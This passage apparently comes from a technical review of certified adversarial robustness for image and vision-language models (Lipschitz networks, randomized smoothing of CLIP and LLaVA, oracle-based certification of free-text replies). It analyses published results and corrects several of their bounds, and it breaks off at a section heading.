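A network with a small, known Lipschitz constant can be certified without a separate verifier. Its certified radius can be computed from that constant and the gap between the top two class scores, so certification takes one forward pass. It is difficult to keep the constant small without making the network too weak to be useful.

For attention, Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with a distance. A token then receives a high weight if its key is close to the query:

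$$s_j=-\frac{\|q-k_j\|_2^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

They proved that this version has a finite Lipschitz constant, even for arbitrarily large inputs, if queries and keys use the same learned matrix. In the earlier example with tokens at 0, $t$ and $-t$, the output's slope at the first token was 67 for $t=10$ with dot products and kept growing with $t^2$. With distances, it is about 1 for $t=10$ and does not exceed about 1.65 for any $t$, because distant tokens receive almost no weight. However, a finite constant can still be too large for a useful certificate, and CLIP and LLaVA were trained with dot products.

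*LipNeXt* goes further and leaves attention out. Kai Hu, Haoqi Hu and Matt Fredrikson designed the network so that no layer can increase the L2 distance between two inputs. The layers' bounds multiply, so a hundred layers that each magnify a change by at most 1.1 give a bound of about 13,800 for the whole network. If each layer's bound is 1, the network's bound is also 1. Most of LipNeXt's layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Its non-linear step replaces some of the values with their absolute values, which cannot increase distances either.

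The network still has to move information between parts of the picture. Hu and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a convolution applied to a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the picture, possibly with a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Without these shifts, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Unlike attention, which combines tokens according to their content, a shift always combines the same neighbours.

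LipNeXt's largest version has two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks for certification had no more than 32 million. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for two L2 radii, 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary / certified accuracy at 0.14 | Ordinary / certified accuracy at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
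| BRONet, with extra generated images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt clearly improves on LiResNet, although it is about forty times as large. At radius 0.14, it leads the best earlier network, BRONet, which has 86 million parameters, by only half a point. But BRONet, unlike LipNeXt, used extra training images from a diffusion model.

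Widening a 32-layer LipNeXt network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised its certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers also helped up to a depth of 64, but increasing the depth to 128 brought no further gain.

Randomized smoothing still certifies many more images at the same radius. Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3% at radius 1, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. However, LipNeXt gives a deterministic certificate from one run, while smoothing needs many runs and has a nonzero error rate.

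### Image and text together

The experiments described here used text, images or driving data, but none used a network that takes both an image and text as input. Shi and colleagues mentioned VisualBERT, an early vision-language transformer, as one use of self-attention, but they certified only text classifiers. Hu and colleagues left training on image-text pairs for future work.

LipNeXt could in principle serve as the image encoder in a model like CLIP, because a dual encoder needs no cross-modal attention. Let $f$ be an image encoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and let $t_i$ be the text vectors of the labels, scaled to length 1. The length of the image vector does not affect which label wins, so it can be ignored. If label $i$ wins, the certified L2 radius is at least

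$$R=\min_{j\ne i}\frac{f(x)\cdot(t_i-t_j)}{\|t_i-t_j\|_2}.$$

This would certify classification with a fixed list of labels in a single run. But it would require training a new encoder, and LipNeXt's 57% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet suggests that the new encoder could lack much of CLIP's ability. The formula also doesn't help with LLaVA, whose language model combines image and text through ordinary attention in every layer.

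The final table lists the largest network used to test each method above. The results use different measures, so they should not be ranked against each other.

| Method | Network | Input and permitted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds, Shi and colleagues | 3 layers, vectors of length 256 | Text, one word vector, L2 | Average radius 0.042 on Yelp, 0.169 on SST |
| Curved softmax bounds, Wei and colleagues | 1 attention layer | MNIST images, 0.02 | 206 of 500 images certified |
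| DeepT | 2 layers, 6 heads | CIFAR-10 images, L-infinity 1/255 | 1 of 69 hard images certified |
| GenBaB, Shi, Jin and colleagues | 2 layers, 6 heads | CIFAR-10 images, L-infinity 1/255 | 56 of 69 hard images certified |
| Exact solver, Liao and colleagues | Transformer with sparsemax | Driving data, smallest change that alters the answer | Transformers tended to be less robust than similar-sized feed-forward networks |
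| *LipNeXt* | 2 billion parameters, no attention | ImageNet images, L2 radius 1 | 22.4% certified accuracy |

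## What has smoothing certified for CLIP and other image encoders?

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds on attention, so it works on CLIP without changing the network. Dual encoders like CLIP are the easy case because, with fixed class prompts, they are ordinary image classifiers, and the usual vote over noisy copies of the image gives the certified radius. But rewording the prompts can change the votes, so every image would then have to be certified again.

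### Reusing work when the prompts change

In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used an approach they call Open Vocabulary Certification to try to avoid repeating the certification for each prompt. Processing 100,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet picture took about 67 seconds with the version of CLIP that uses a ResNet-50 image encoder. CLIP's developers suggest 80 prompt templates for ImageNet, so certifying a sample of 500 pictures with every template would take about a month at that speed.

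One of their methods borrows the certificate of a known prompt. Suppose the known prompt's winning class has a share of at least $p_A$ of the votes. The method runs the new prompt on 10,000 of the same noisy copies and counts how often the two prompts give different answers. If the true rate of disagreement is at most $\zeta$, the same class has a share of at least $p_A-\zeta$ under the new prompt, and the radius is

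$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A-\zeta).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.95$ and $\zeta=0.01$, the radius falls from 0.41 to 0.39. If no known prompt agrees on at least 99% of the copies, the method runs the full certification.

Even prompts whose text vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.98 often gave very different vote shares, so Nirala and colleagues had to abandon their plan to choose a known prompt by text similarity. Their method instead compares predictions separately for each picture. With 70 known prompts and $\sigma=0.25$, it found a match for about 30% of ImageNet pictures and ran 1.32 times as fast as ordinary certification. At $\sigma=1$, hardly any prompts matched, and the method was slightly slower than certifying from scratch.

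The stated error rate also needs correcting. The method uses the same 10,000 copies to pick the closest of 70 prompts and to estimate that prompt's disagreement, which makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. Dividing the permitted error rate among the 70 candidates would fix this with little downside.

Caching saves far more time. The image vectors of the noisy copies do not depend on the prompt, so Nirala and colleagues store all 100,000 of them. Certifying a new prompt then only requires loading these vectors and comparing them with the new text vectors, which takes about 1.44 seconds instead of 67. This cuts the month of computation above to about 25 hours. The radius is identical to that from a full run on the same noisy copies. Larger encoders take longer to run, so caching speeds up certification even more for them, by up to about 1,000 times.

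The cache takes 204.8 megabytes per picture at each noise level, or about 100 gigabytes for 500 pictures at one noise level. Each certificate is valid at the stated error rate only if the user chose the prompt without looking at the cached votes. Someone who tries hundreds of prompts on one cache and keeps the one with the largest radius will overestimate that radius on average.

To save space, Nirala and colleagues also tried replacing the stored vectors with a multivariate normal distribution that has the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If the rows of $P$ are the text vectors, the class scores then follow

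$$\mathcal{N}(P\mu,\ P\Sigma P^{T}),$$

and the computer can draw votes from this distribution without running CLIP or loading the cache. Storage falls to 8.4 megabytes per picture, and certification is about 137 times as fast as a full run. But the real image vectors need not be normally distributed, and some of the larger radii came out above those from ordinary smoothing. Reducing $p_A$ by 1% removed these overestimates in the tests. This is a rule of thumb without a proof, so the results are estimates of a certificate rather than certificates. The reduction also keeps $p_A$ below 0.99 and the radius below 0.58 at $\sigma=0.25$, compared with a ceiling of 0.95 for 100,000 real votes.

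None of the three methods makes the certificates larger. CLIP was trained on clean images, and Nirala and colleagues found that its certified accuracy dropped considerably as they added more noise.

### Noise added after preprocessing

The radii in this work are smaller than they look, because Nirala and colleagues add the noise after CLIP's preprocessing. That step resizes the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, scales the colour values to lie between 0 and 1, subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by the channel's standard deviation, which is about 0.27. The division makes every pixel change about 3.7 times as large. A radius $R$ measured after preprocessing therefore corresponds to a radius of only about

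$$R_{\text{pixel}}\approx 0.27\,R$$

on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

The noise shrinks by the same factor. Noise of 0.25 after preprocessing is about 0.07 on the pixel scale, and Nirala and colleagues' highest level, 1.0, is about 0.27. The lowest level Cohen and colleagues used on ImageNet was 0.25 on the pixel scale. So CLIP's accuracy falls sharply at noise levels where classifiers trained for noise remain fairly accurate.

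CIFAR-10 radii need a second conversion because CLIP enlarges the images from 32 to 224 pixels on each side. Each original pixel then covers about 49 new ones, so resizing multiplies the L2 norm of a change to the original image by about $\sqrt{49}=7$. The radius in original pixels is therefore about a seventh of the one above, and the two conversions together divide the radius by about 26.

At $\sigma=0.25$, the largest possible radius is 0.95, reached when all 100,000 votes agree. This is equivalent to 0.26 on the pixel scale and about 0.037 in the original CIFAR-10 picture, which covers a change of one brightness step in about 90 of the picture's 3,072 colour values. For large photographs, resizing works against the attacker, because shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels and usually makes a change smaller.

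Nirala and colleagues themselves point out the difference in units. When they added the noise to the original ImageNet pictures instead, they could certify very little. They also found that CLIP was less robust on CIFAR-10 than ResNet-101, a conventional image classifier, even though CLIP's radii came from the enlarged and rescaled pictures and ResNet-101's came from the originals.

### Learning prompts that tolerate noise

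*PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) handles the noise by adjusting the text prompts rather than putting a denoiser in front of CLIP, and it leaves both encoders unchanged. It works with medical versions of CLIP, for which retraining is expensive and data are scarce. The method replaces the words around the class name in each prompt with a few learned vectors. Training adds noise to labelled images and adjusts these vectors until the model classifies the noisy images correctly.

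This few-shot version uses 16 labelled pictures per class. A zero-shot version needs no labels. It makes 100 noisy copies of a single test picture and changes the prompts by one training step to make the model's average prediction over the copies more confident. The full method first learns prompts from the labelled pictures and then adjusts them for each test picture.

Hussein and colleagues tested three medical models on six datasets of tissue images and X-rays. They used pixel values between 0 and 1, so the radii need no conversion. The table shows PLIP's certified accuracy, in percent, on KatherColon, a dataset with nine classes. PLIP was trained on microscope images of tissue. Each vote used 10,000 noisy copies, and each figure is the best over several noise levels.

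| Method | L2 radius 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP with ordinary prompts | 49.4 | 38.2 | 20.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Prompts learned from clean pictures | 66.7 | 56.0 | 16.4 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 57.0 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| Zero-shot version | 53.4 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 27.4 |
| Few-shot version | 78.2 | 67.6 | 52.2 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| Full method | 81.8 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 48.4 | 45.6 |

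With ordinary prompts, PLIP falls to 11% at radius 1, the score a constant answer would get on nine equally common classes. The full method looks far better than everything else, but its certificates have a gap. The smoothing theorem assumes that the same base model votes on noisy copies of both the original and the attacked picture. If the method learns new prompts from each test picture, an attacker who changes the picture also changes the prompts, and therefore the base model.

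Choosing the noise level separately for each picture creates the same difficulty, and Sun and colleagues needed an extra proof to resolve it. Hussein and colleagues rely on the standard theorem, which does not cover prompts that change with the picture. Their certificate would hold if the model kept the prompts learned from the clean picture, but an operator who receives an attacked picture does not have the clean one.

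The way the zero-shot version learns probably also inflates the computed radius. It rewards agreement among the noisy copies, even on the wrong class, and near-unanimous votes give a large radius. This would explain why the values in the zero-shot row hardly fall between radius 0.5 and 1.5.

The few-shot version does not have this problem, because its prompts stay fixed during testing. At radius 0.5, it certifies 52.2% of the images, compared with 16.4% for prompts learned from clean examples, so adding noise during training clearly helps here. The comparison with the diffusion denoiser is less certain. The two are level at radius 1, and the few-shot version had labelled images from the same dataset while the denoiser had none. Every figure for the denoiser is also a whole percentage, which suggests it was tested on only 100 images rather than 500.

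Results on X-rays are weaker. On a COVID dataset with two classes, the few-shot version certified 58.0% of pictures at radius 0.1 and 47.6% at 0.5. Its ordinary accuracy at the higher noise level was 52.0%, hardly better than guessing if the classes are equally common. The method is fast, however. Learning the prompts took 40 seconds and certification took 1.9 seconds per picture, while the diffusion denoiser needed 4 minutes 40 seconds per picture.

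*PromptSmooth* appeared at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference that publishes its reviews. One senior reviewer recommended rejection and asked why an attacker would keep to an L2 limit. In their reply to the reviewers, Hussein and colleagues had claimed robustness against "any norm-based adversarial attack". That claim is too broad, because their certificates cover every attack method but only for changes within the L2 radius.

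### Changes described in words

An L2 radius does not cover a photograph of the same object in another colour or from another side. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, try to certify CLIP against such changes without noise or sampling. They describe the change with two prompts, for example "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The two text vectors span a plane in CLIP's vector space. The image vector $z$ has one part in this plane and one part perpendicular to it, $z_\perp$. Yang and colleagues model the change by rotating the first part and leaving the second alone:

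$$\gamma(\varphi)=r\,(\cos\varphi\; e_1+\sin\varphi\; e_2)+z_\perp.$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane, $r$ is the length of the part being rotated, and the angle $\varphi$ sets how far it has rotated. The result always has length 1, like the original image vector.

The class scores are dot products, so the lead of one class over another along this path has the simple form

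$$m(\varphi)=A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C,$$

with constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ that follow from the image and text vectors. Solving $m(\varphi)=0$ for every pair of classes gives all the angles at which the label could change. Between two neighbouring solutions, the label is certain to stay the same. For one picture of a gyoza, the label holds for the first 77% of the way towards "triangular" and then changes to "samosa".

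These intervals are exact, but they describe an arc of vectors inside CLIP. Nothing guarantees that the image vector of a real triangular gyoza lies on that arc. Yang and colleagues allow for an error by assuming that the real vector is at most a distance $\delta$ from the path. If $u_y$ and $u_c$ are the text vectors of the predicted class and a rival, the label is safe if for every rival

$$m(\varphi)>\delta\,\|u_y-u_c\|_2.$$

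This condition can certify a label only if $\delta$ is below 1, because the lead $m(\varphi)$ is the dot product of a unit vector with $u_y-u_c$ and so cannot exceed $\|u_y-u_c\|_2$. Yang and colleagues define $\delta$ as a limit on the distance between matching image and text vectors. A distance below 1 means a cosine similarity above 0.5, but matching pairs in CLIP usually have similarities of only about 0.3, so under this definition the condition would normally certify nothing.

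The path starts at an image vector, so the distance between a real changed picture and the path may be much smaller, but Yang and colleagues did not measure it. They chose values of $\delta$ and checked randomly sampled vectors within that distance, which tests the algebra but not the assumption about pictures.

They also tested the path built from prompts against sequences of pictures. For each sequence, they fitted an arc to the image vectors, measured the share of the arc on which the label stayed the same, and compared it with the same share for the path. For generated pictures of pets with changing texture, the two shares differed by 7.4 percentage points on average. An older method, which uses a straight line between the first and last pictures, gave a difference of 18.1 points. Results on real photographs varied widely, with a difference of 11.3 points for the colour of cars and 26.8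 points for the viewpoint of aircraft. For aircraft backgrounds, the straight line did slightly better.

The test on real photographs is also partly circular, because Yang and colleagues used the model itself to order the photographs. Their method is useful for finding changes CLIP may be sensitive to, but it has not proved that CLIP keeps its label for any real photograph that differs in colour, shape or viewpoint.

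### Smoothing the image vector

Other researchers have tried to certify the image vector itself, so that one guarantee could serve several tasks. Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing (2021) extended randomized smoothing to outputs whose distances from each other can be measured. It returns a point close to many of the outputs for noisy copies of the input and bounds how far an attacker can move that point. In 2022, Pautov and colleagues smoothed the vectors that a network uses to classify pictures from a few examples. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the angle between the clean and attacked image vectors, because CLIP compares vectors by angle.

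Let $f$ be an encoder whose output has length 1. The smoothed encoder returns the average output over noisy copies:

$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The guarantee depends on how well the encoder's output survives noise on the clean picture. Xia and colleagues measure this with a score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat S(x)=\tfrac12\Big(1+\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(f(x+\varepsilon),\,f(x)\big)\big]\Big).$$

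For every change $\delta$ that is small enough to keep the right-hand side positive, they prove that

$$\cos\big(\hat f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)\ \ge\ 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\hat S(x)\big)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)-1.$$

The proof follows the one for classification, except that each noisy copy contributes its similarity to the clean vector, a number between 0 and 1, instead of a vote of 0 or 1 for the winning class. The worst encoder is again one whose similarity drops from 1 to 0 at a plane perpendicular to the attack, so the average similarity falls at the same rate as the vote share. The bound also holds for the cosine, because the average of unit vectors has a length of at most 1, and dividing a positive dot product by this length cannot lower it.

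The guarantee weakens quickly as the change grows. Suppose a picture scores 0.9, which means its noisy and clean vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.8.

| L2 size of the change | Guaranteed cosine similarity | Largest possible angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 37° |
| 0.25 σ | 0.70 | 46° |
| 0.5 σ | 0.57 | 56° |
| 0.75 σ | 0.40 | 66° |
| σ | 0.22 | 77° |

For a change as large as $\sigma$, the bound is $2\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)-1)-1 = 2\Phi(0.28)-1 = 2\times0.61-1 = 0.22$, so the attacked vector could be almost perpendicular to the clean one. The guarantee ends when the change reaches $1.28\,\sigma$.

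### The booster and its results

Ordinary encoders have low scores because noise changes their output too much. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and add two small networks, which they call the Gaussian Smoothness Booster. The first, a denoiser with about 10 million parameters, cleans the image before the encoder runs. It learns to restore the original pixels and to keep the encoder's output close to its output for the clean image. The second network adjusts the encoder's output to bring it closer still, while keeping the mean and spread of its entries about the same. The theorem still applies because the denoiser, encoder and second network together form another encoder.

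Xia and colleagues trained a booster for each of three dual encoders on 5,000 ImageNet pictures from 50 classes. They tested the boosters on 2,500 other pictures from the same classes, so the results do not measure how well they work on new classes. They count a picture as protected at a given radius if the guaranteed cosine similarity is above 0.5. The table gives their results for $\sigma=0.5$.

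| Encoder | Average radius without booster | Average radius with booster | Protected at 0.25, with booster | Protected at 0.5, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% |

Without the booster, at most 5.6% of pictures were protected at radius 0.25. Direct attacks suggest that the true limits are well beyond the certified ones. With the booster, 98.0% of pictures stayed above a cosine similarity of 0.5 under the stronger of two attacks on CLIP's image vector at an L2 size of 2. This share fell to 58.2% at size 4 and 5.4% at size 8.

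The theorem requires the true score $\hat S(x)$, but Xia and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 noisy copies. Ordinary smoothing includes a confidence bound for such an estimate, and they state none. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, would subtract about 0.019 from the estimate at an error rate of 0.001. An estimate of 0.9 would become 0.881, and the guarantee at a change of $\sigma$ would drop from 0.22 to 0.14. Without this correction, which is simple and usually modest, the published figures are estimates rather than certificates with a known error rate.

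### From vectors back to labels

A bound on the angle is enough to certify a label if the model chooses the text vector closest in direction to the image vector. Let $a_y$ and $a_k$ be the clean picture's cosine similarities with the winning text and a rival, and $\rho$ the similarity between the two texts. The winner stays ahead of this rival as long as the attacked and clean image vectors have a cosine similarity above

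$$\gamma=\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

With $\gamma^*$ for the largest such threshold over all rivals, Xia and colleagues obtain the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\hat S(x)\big)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\gamma^*}{2}\right)\right).$$

They tested this on the 50 ImageNet classes with a small trained classification layer on top of each encoder. With the booster and $\sigma=0.5$, they report certified accuracies for CLIP of 72.6% at radius 0.5 and 50.0% at radius 1, compared with 73.3% and 53.0% for ordinary randomized smoothing of the same system. The new method therefore does not increase the certified radius for classification, even though the comparison slightly favours it because only the ordinary method used a confidence bound. These figures are not comparable with the usual ImageNet results, which cover 1,000 classes.

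The classification results do not fit the earlier results for image vectors. Even in the best case, $\gamma^*=0$, the label's radius can exceed the radius for a cosine similarity of 0.5 by only $0.674\,\sigma$, or 0.34. A label radius of 1 would thus require a vector radius of at least 0.66. Fewer than 10% of the pictures reached that vector radius for CLIP, but Xia and colleagues report certified labels at radius 1 for 50%. They explain that a label tolerates more movement than a vector, but this cannot account for the whole difference. They probably computed the classification score from the trained layer's output, which noise may affect much less than CLIP's own image vector.

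Choosing the right caption for a picture is harder because many captions are similar. On COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of the pictures. With the booster and $\sigma=0.25$, this fell to 45.2% without any attack, and certified accuracy was 19.6% at radius 0.125 and 10.8% at radius 0.25.

Close captions are difficult to certify because the attacked image vector must stay almost unchanged. For example, if the winning caption leads by 0.05 and the two text vectors have a similarity of 0.8, then $\gamma$ is 0.997, and the score must exceed 0.998 to certify any radius.

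Xia and colleagues nevertheless report a radius of at least 0.5 for 9.3% of the COCO pictures at $\sigma=0.25$. To reach that radius with captions as close as in the example, $\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x))$ would have to be about 4.95, which requires an average cosine similarity within about a millionth of 1. With a confidence bound at an error rate of 0.001, the value could not exceed 3.2 even if 10,000 noisy copies all had perfect similarity. Many of these larger radii would probably disappear with such a bound.

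### What a language model does with a protected vector

LLaVA passes the image encoder's output to a language model, so smoothing the encoder might also protect the model's replies. Xia and colleagues tested this with attacks that changed each colour value by up to 16/255. They averaged the encoder's output over only eight noisy copies and ran the language model once. This took 0.89 seconds per picture, compared with 0.53 seconds for a single copy.

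The defence worked well against these attacks. On 500 pictures from ten ImageNet classes, the strongest attack reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 92.4% to 3.8% without the defence, but only to 87.2% when the encoder had both smoothing and the booster. With smoothing alone, accuracy was 70.4%. Attacks of up to 32/255 reduced accuracy to 35.2% even with both smoothing and the booster.

These results are not certified. A change of 16/255 in every colour value of a 336 by 336 picture has an L2 norm of about 36, more than a hundred times the average certified radius for CLIP at the same noise level. An average over eight copies may also differ noticeably from the exact average in the theorem. Using 64 copies instead of 8 increased the measured similarity under one attack from 0.590 to 0.609, but took 4.04 seconds per picture. The attackers had full access to the encoder and the booster, but they targeted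 the image features and not LLaVA's reply, so an attack that also used the language model might do better.

A larger problem is that the theorem limits how far the image vector can turn, but not how much the language model's reply can change as a result. This would be true even with unlimited copies and much smaller attacks. A cosine similarity of at least 0.5 allows any vector within 60 degrees of the clean one, and no one has proved that LLaVA gives an equivalent reply for all of them.

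Xia and colleagues' measurements show that the similarity poorly predicts the reply. The table gives their results for 100 captioned pictures under AttackVLM, an attack that tries to make LLaVA describe a different picture. FARE and TeCoA are versions of the CLIP encoder trained on attacked pictures.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Average similarity of clean and attacked features | Correct captions | Captions matching the attacker's target |
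|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.430 | 3% | 88% |
| FARE | 0.499 | 18% | 44% |
| TeCoA | 0.606 | 17% | 43% |
| Original with smoothing and booster | 0.598 | 71% | 4% |

TeCoA and the smoothed encoder have almost the same average similarity, but TeCoA produces 17% correct captions and the smoothed encoder 71%. Xia and colleagues attribute the poor results of FARE and TeCoA partly to their training, which shifts the features away from those the language model was trained on. This shift can explain only part of the loss, since LLaVA with TeCoA still captioned 76% of unattacked pictures correctly. The attack succeeded on 43% of the pictures despite an average similarity above 0.6.

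A single similarity score can also stay high despite a large local change. LLaVA-1.5 takes 576 image tokens as input. If the tokens have equal norms and are joined into one long vector, reversing the direction of one token lowers the cosine similarity only to 0.997. That token might contain the detail the reply depends on, such as a digit on a sign.

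## Can a model that writes free text be certified?

Xia and colleagues bounded LLaVA's image features but not its replies. Smoothing can cover the replies too if the whole model runs on each noisy copy of the picture and each complete reply counts as one vote. But a certificate needs a class with more than half of the votes, and free text rarely produces one. Suppose LLaVA describes all 1,000 noisy copies of a picture correctly but uses ten wordings equally often. If every distinct sentence is a class, each class gets 10% of the votes and the algorithm abstains. Longer replies split the vote further. A model that picks its usual word at each of 100 positions with probability 0.99 produces its usual reply only 37% of the time.

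### Sorting the replies into classes

Seferis and colleagues describe three versions of their oracle, a second model that sorts replies into classes. One version, for content moderation, labels each reply harmful or harmless. The vision-language model and the oracle together then form a two-class classifier, so the usual smoothing theorem applies. Another version is for a service robot with a short list of commands, such as "base-forward" and "gripper-open". Each command is a class, and the oracle only has to correct typos.

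The most general version groups replies by meaning. For each reply, the algorithm uses the oracle to check whether a stored reply has the same meaning. If one does, it adds 1 to that reply's count. Otherwise it stores the new reply with a count of 1. It then returns the stored reply with the highest count, and this count determines the certified radius.

### When the oracle makes mistakes

The share of replies that the oracle labels harmless, $q$, may differ from the share that really is harmless, $p$. Seferis and colleagues assume that the oracle errs at the same rate $e$ in both directions, which gives

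$$q=p(1-e)+(1-p)e,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

Inserting the Clopper-Pearson lower bound for $q$ gives a lower bound for $p$. If the bound for $q$ is 0.9 and the error rate $e$ is 0.05, the corrected share is 0.944, and the radius at $\sigma=0.5$ rises from 0.64 to 0.80. The correction increases the radius because symmetric errors move the observed share towards one half. Seferis and colleagues conclude that an operator who knows only that $e$ is below 0.5 can safely use $q$ without correction.

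The formula requires the exact error rate, although $e$ is introduced as an upper bound. If 80% of the replies are harmless and the oracle never errs, using an upper bound of $e=0.1$ gives 87.5%, which is too high. The cautious choice is $e=0$, which leaves $q$ unchanged.

The assumption of equal error rates matters more. Suppose the oracle labels 30% of harmful replies harmless and never makes the opposite mistake. If 60% of the replies are harmless, the observed share is

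$$q=0.6+0.3\times0.4=0.72.$$

At $\sigma=0.5$ this gives a radius of 0.29, but the true share supports only 0.13. The oracle's overall error rate is 12%, below the theorem's limit of 50%, yet applying the correction with $e=0.12$ increases the overestimate by raising the radius to 0.40. If only 40% of the replies are harmless, the oracle still labels 58% of all replies harmless, and with enough votes the algorithm certifies "harmless" for a picture even though most replies to it are harmful.

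Seferis and colleagues expect a strong language model to be a nearly perfect oracle, but they report no error rate for the one they used. Their prompt includes the reply but not the user's request, so the model has little information for judging a reply as short as "Yes, that would work". Unequal error rates do occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found 8 false positives and 16 false negatives for a language-model judge on a different task, checking recommended titles against a catalogue.

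A correction with two error rates has existed since 1978. Let $a$ be the share of harmful replies that the oracle labels harmless, and $b$ the share of harmless replies that it labels harmful. Then

$$p=\frac{q-a}{1-a-b}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this formula to correct test scores, estimating both rates from examples with known true labels. If $a=b=e$, the formula becomes that of Seferis and colleagues. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero.

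A certificate needs only a lower bound on $p$, so it can do without $b$. Setting $b=0$ gives the lowest possible $p$, and the share of harmful replies is then at most

$$1-p\ \le\ \frac{1-q}{1-a}.$$

With $a=0.3$ and $q=0.99$, at most 1.4% of the replies are harmful, and the radius falls only from 1.16 to 1.10. One-sided errors therefore matter most when the majority is narrow. Bounding $a$ requires human labelling. If the oracle recognises all 300 replies in a sample that people have labelled harmful, $a$ is at most 2.3% with 99.9% confidence, provided that the sample is typical of the harmful replies the model gives for this picture.

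Without any assumption about errors, the certificate still guarantees that the oracle would label most of the noisy replies harmless for every picture within the radius. In content moderation, however, an ordinary output filter can provide much of the same protection. The oracle reads the model's single reply, and the filter blocks it if the oracle labels it "harmful". No user then sees a reply with that label, whatever the picture, and the model writes one reply instead of hundreds. Smoothing offers more than the filter only if $a$ is known to be small. The theorem then applies to the true labels, so most replies stay harmless within the radius even if the attacker finds a picture whose replies the oracle misjudges.

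"Most" may still be too weak for the user, who receives a single reply. If 99% of the noisy replies are harmless and $\sigma=0.5$, a change of size 1.0 lies within the certified radius but could lower that share to 63%. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the radius within which the share stays above any chosen threshold $\tau$:

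$$R=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big).$$

For a safety filter, they choose a threshold far below one half, so that the filter keeps flagging an unsafe input even when only a small share of the votes are "unsafe". A guarantee about individual replies needs a high threshold instead. In the example above, requiring at least 95% of the replies to stay harmless reduces the radius from 1.16 to 0.34.

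### Classes that depend on the sample

The grouping algorithm does not provide the fixed base model that the smoothing theorem needs, because its groups depend on which replies come first. Suppose the model estimates the size of a crowd at 50, 55 or 60 people, and the oracle treats estimates as equivalent if they differ by at most 5. If the first reply is 55, all three estimates join one group, but if it is 50, a reply of 60 starts a new group. The winning group's share can therefore change even though the model's behaviour has not.

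More stored replies also mean more chances for a false match. If the oracle wrongly accepts 1% of comparisons, comparing a new reply with 20 stored ones gives an 18% chance of at least one false match. The theorem on oracle errors allows only two kinds of reply. Extending it to groups that the algorithm creates as it runs is not straightforward, although Seferis and colleagues call the extension to more classes straightforward.

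One way to repair this is to draw a small first sample, choose a reference reply from it and fix two classes, "equivalent to the reference" and "everything else". A second sample then provides the votes. The certificate means that for every picture within the radius, the oracle would judge most noisy replies equivalent to the reference. But an operator who receives an attacked picture does not have that reference and has to find the winning group from new replies. With an inconsistent oracle like the one in the crowd example, those replies could match the reference without matching each other.

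The second sample also keeps the usual confidence bound valid, whereas Seferis and colleagues choose the winner and bound its share from a single sample. With two fixed classes this does little harm, since each class could be wrongly certified with a probability of at most 0.001, or 0.002 in total. Halving the permitted error rate restores the original guarantee and lowers the largest radius for 1,000 copies only from 1.23 to 1.21. For content moderation, this correction is unnecessary if the operator decides in advance to certify only "harmless". *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) explains that with more classes, bounding all the shares from one sample requires simultaneous confidence intervals. Those intervals also assume that the classes were fixed beforehand.

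### Results for LLaVA

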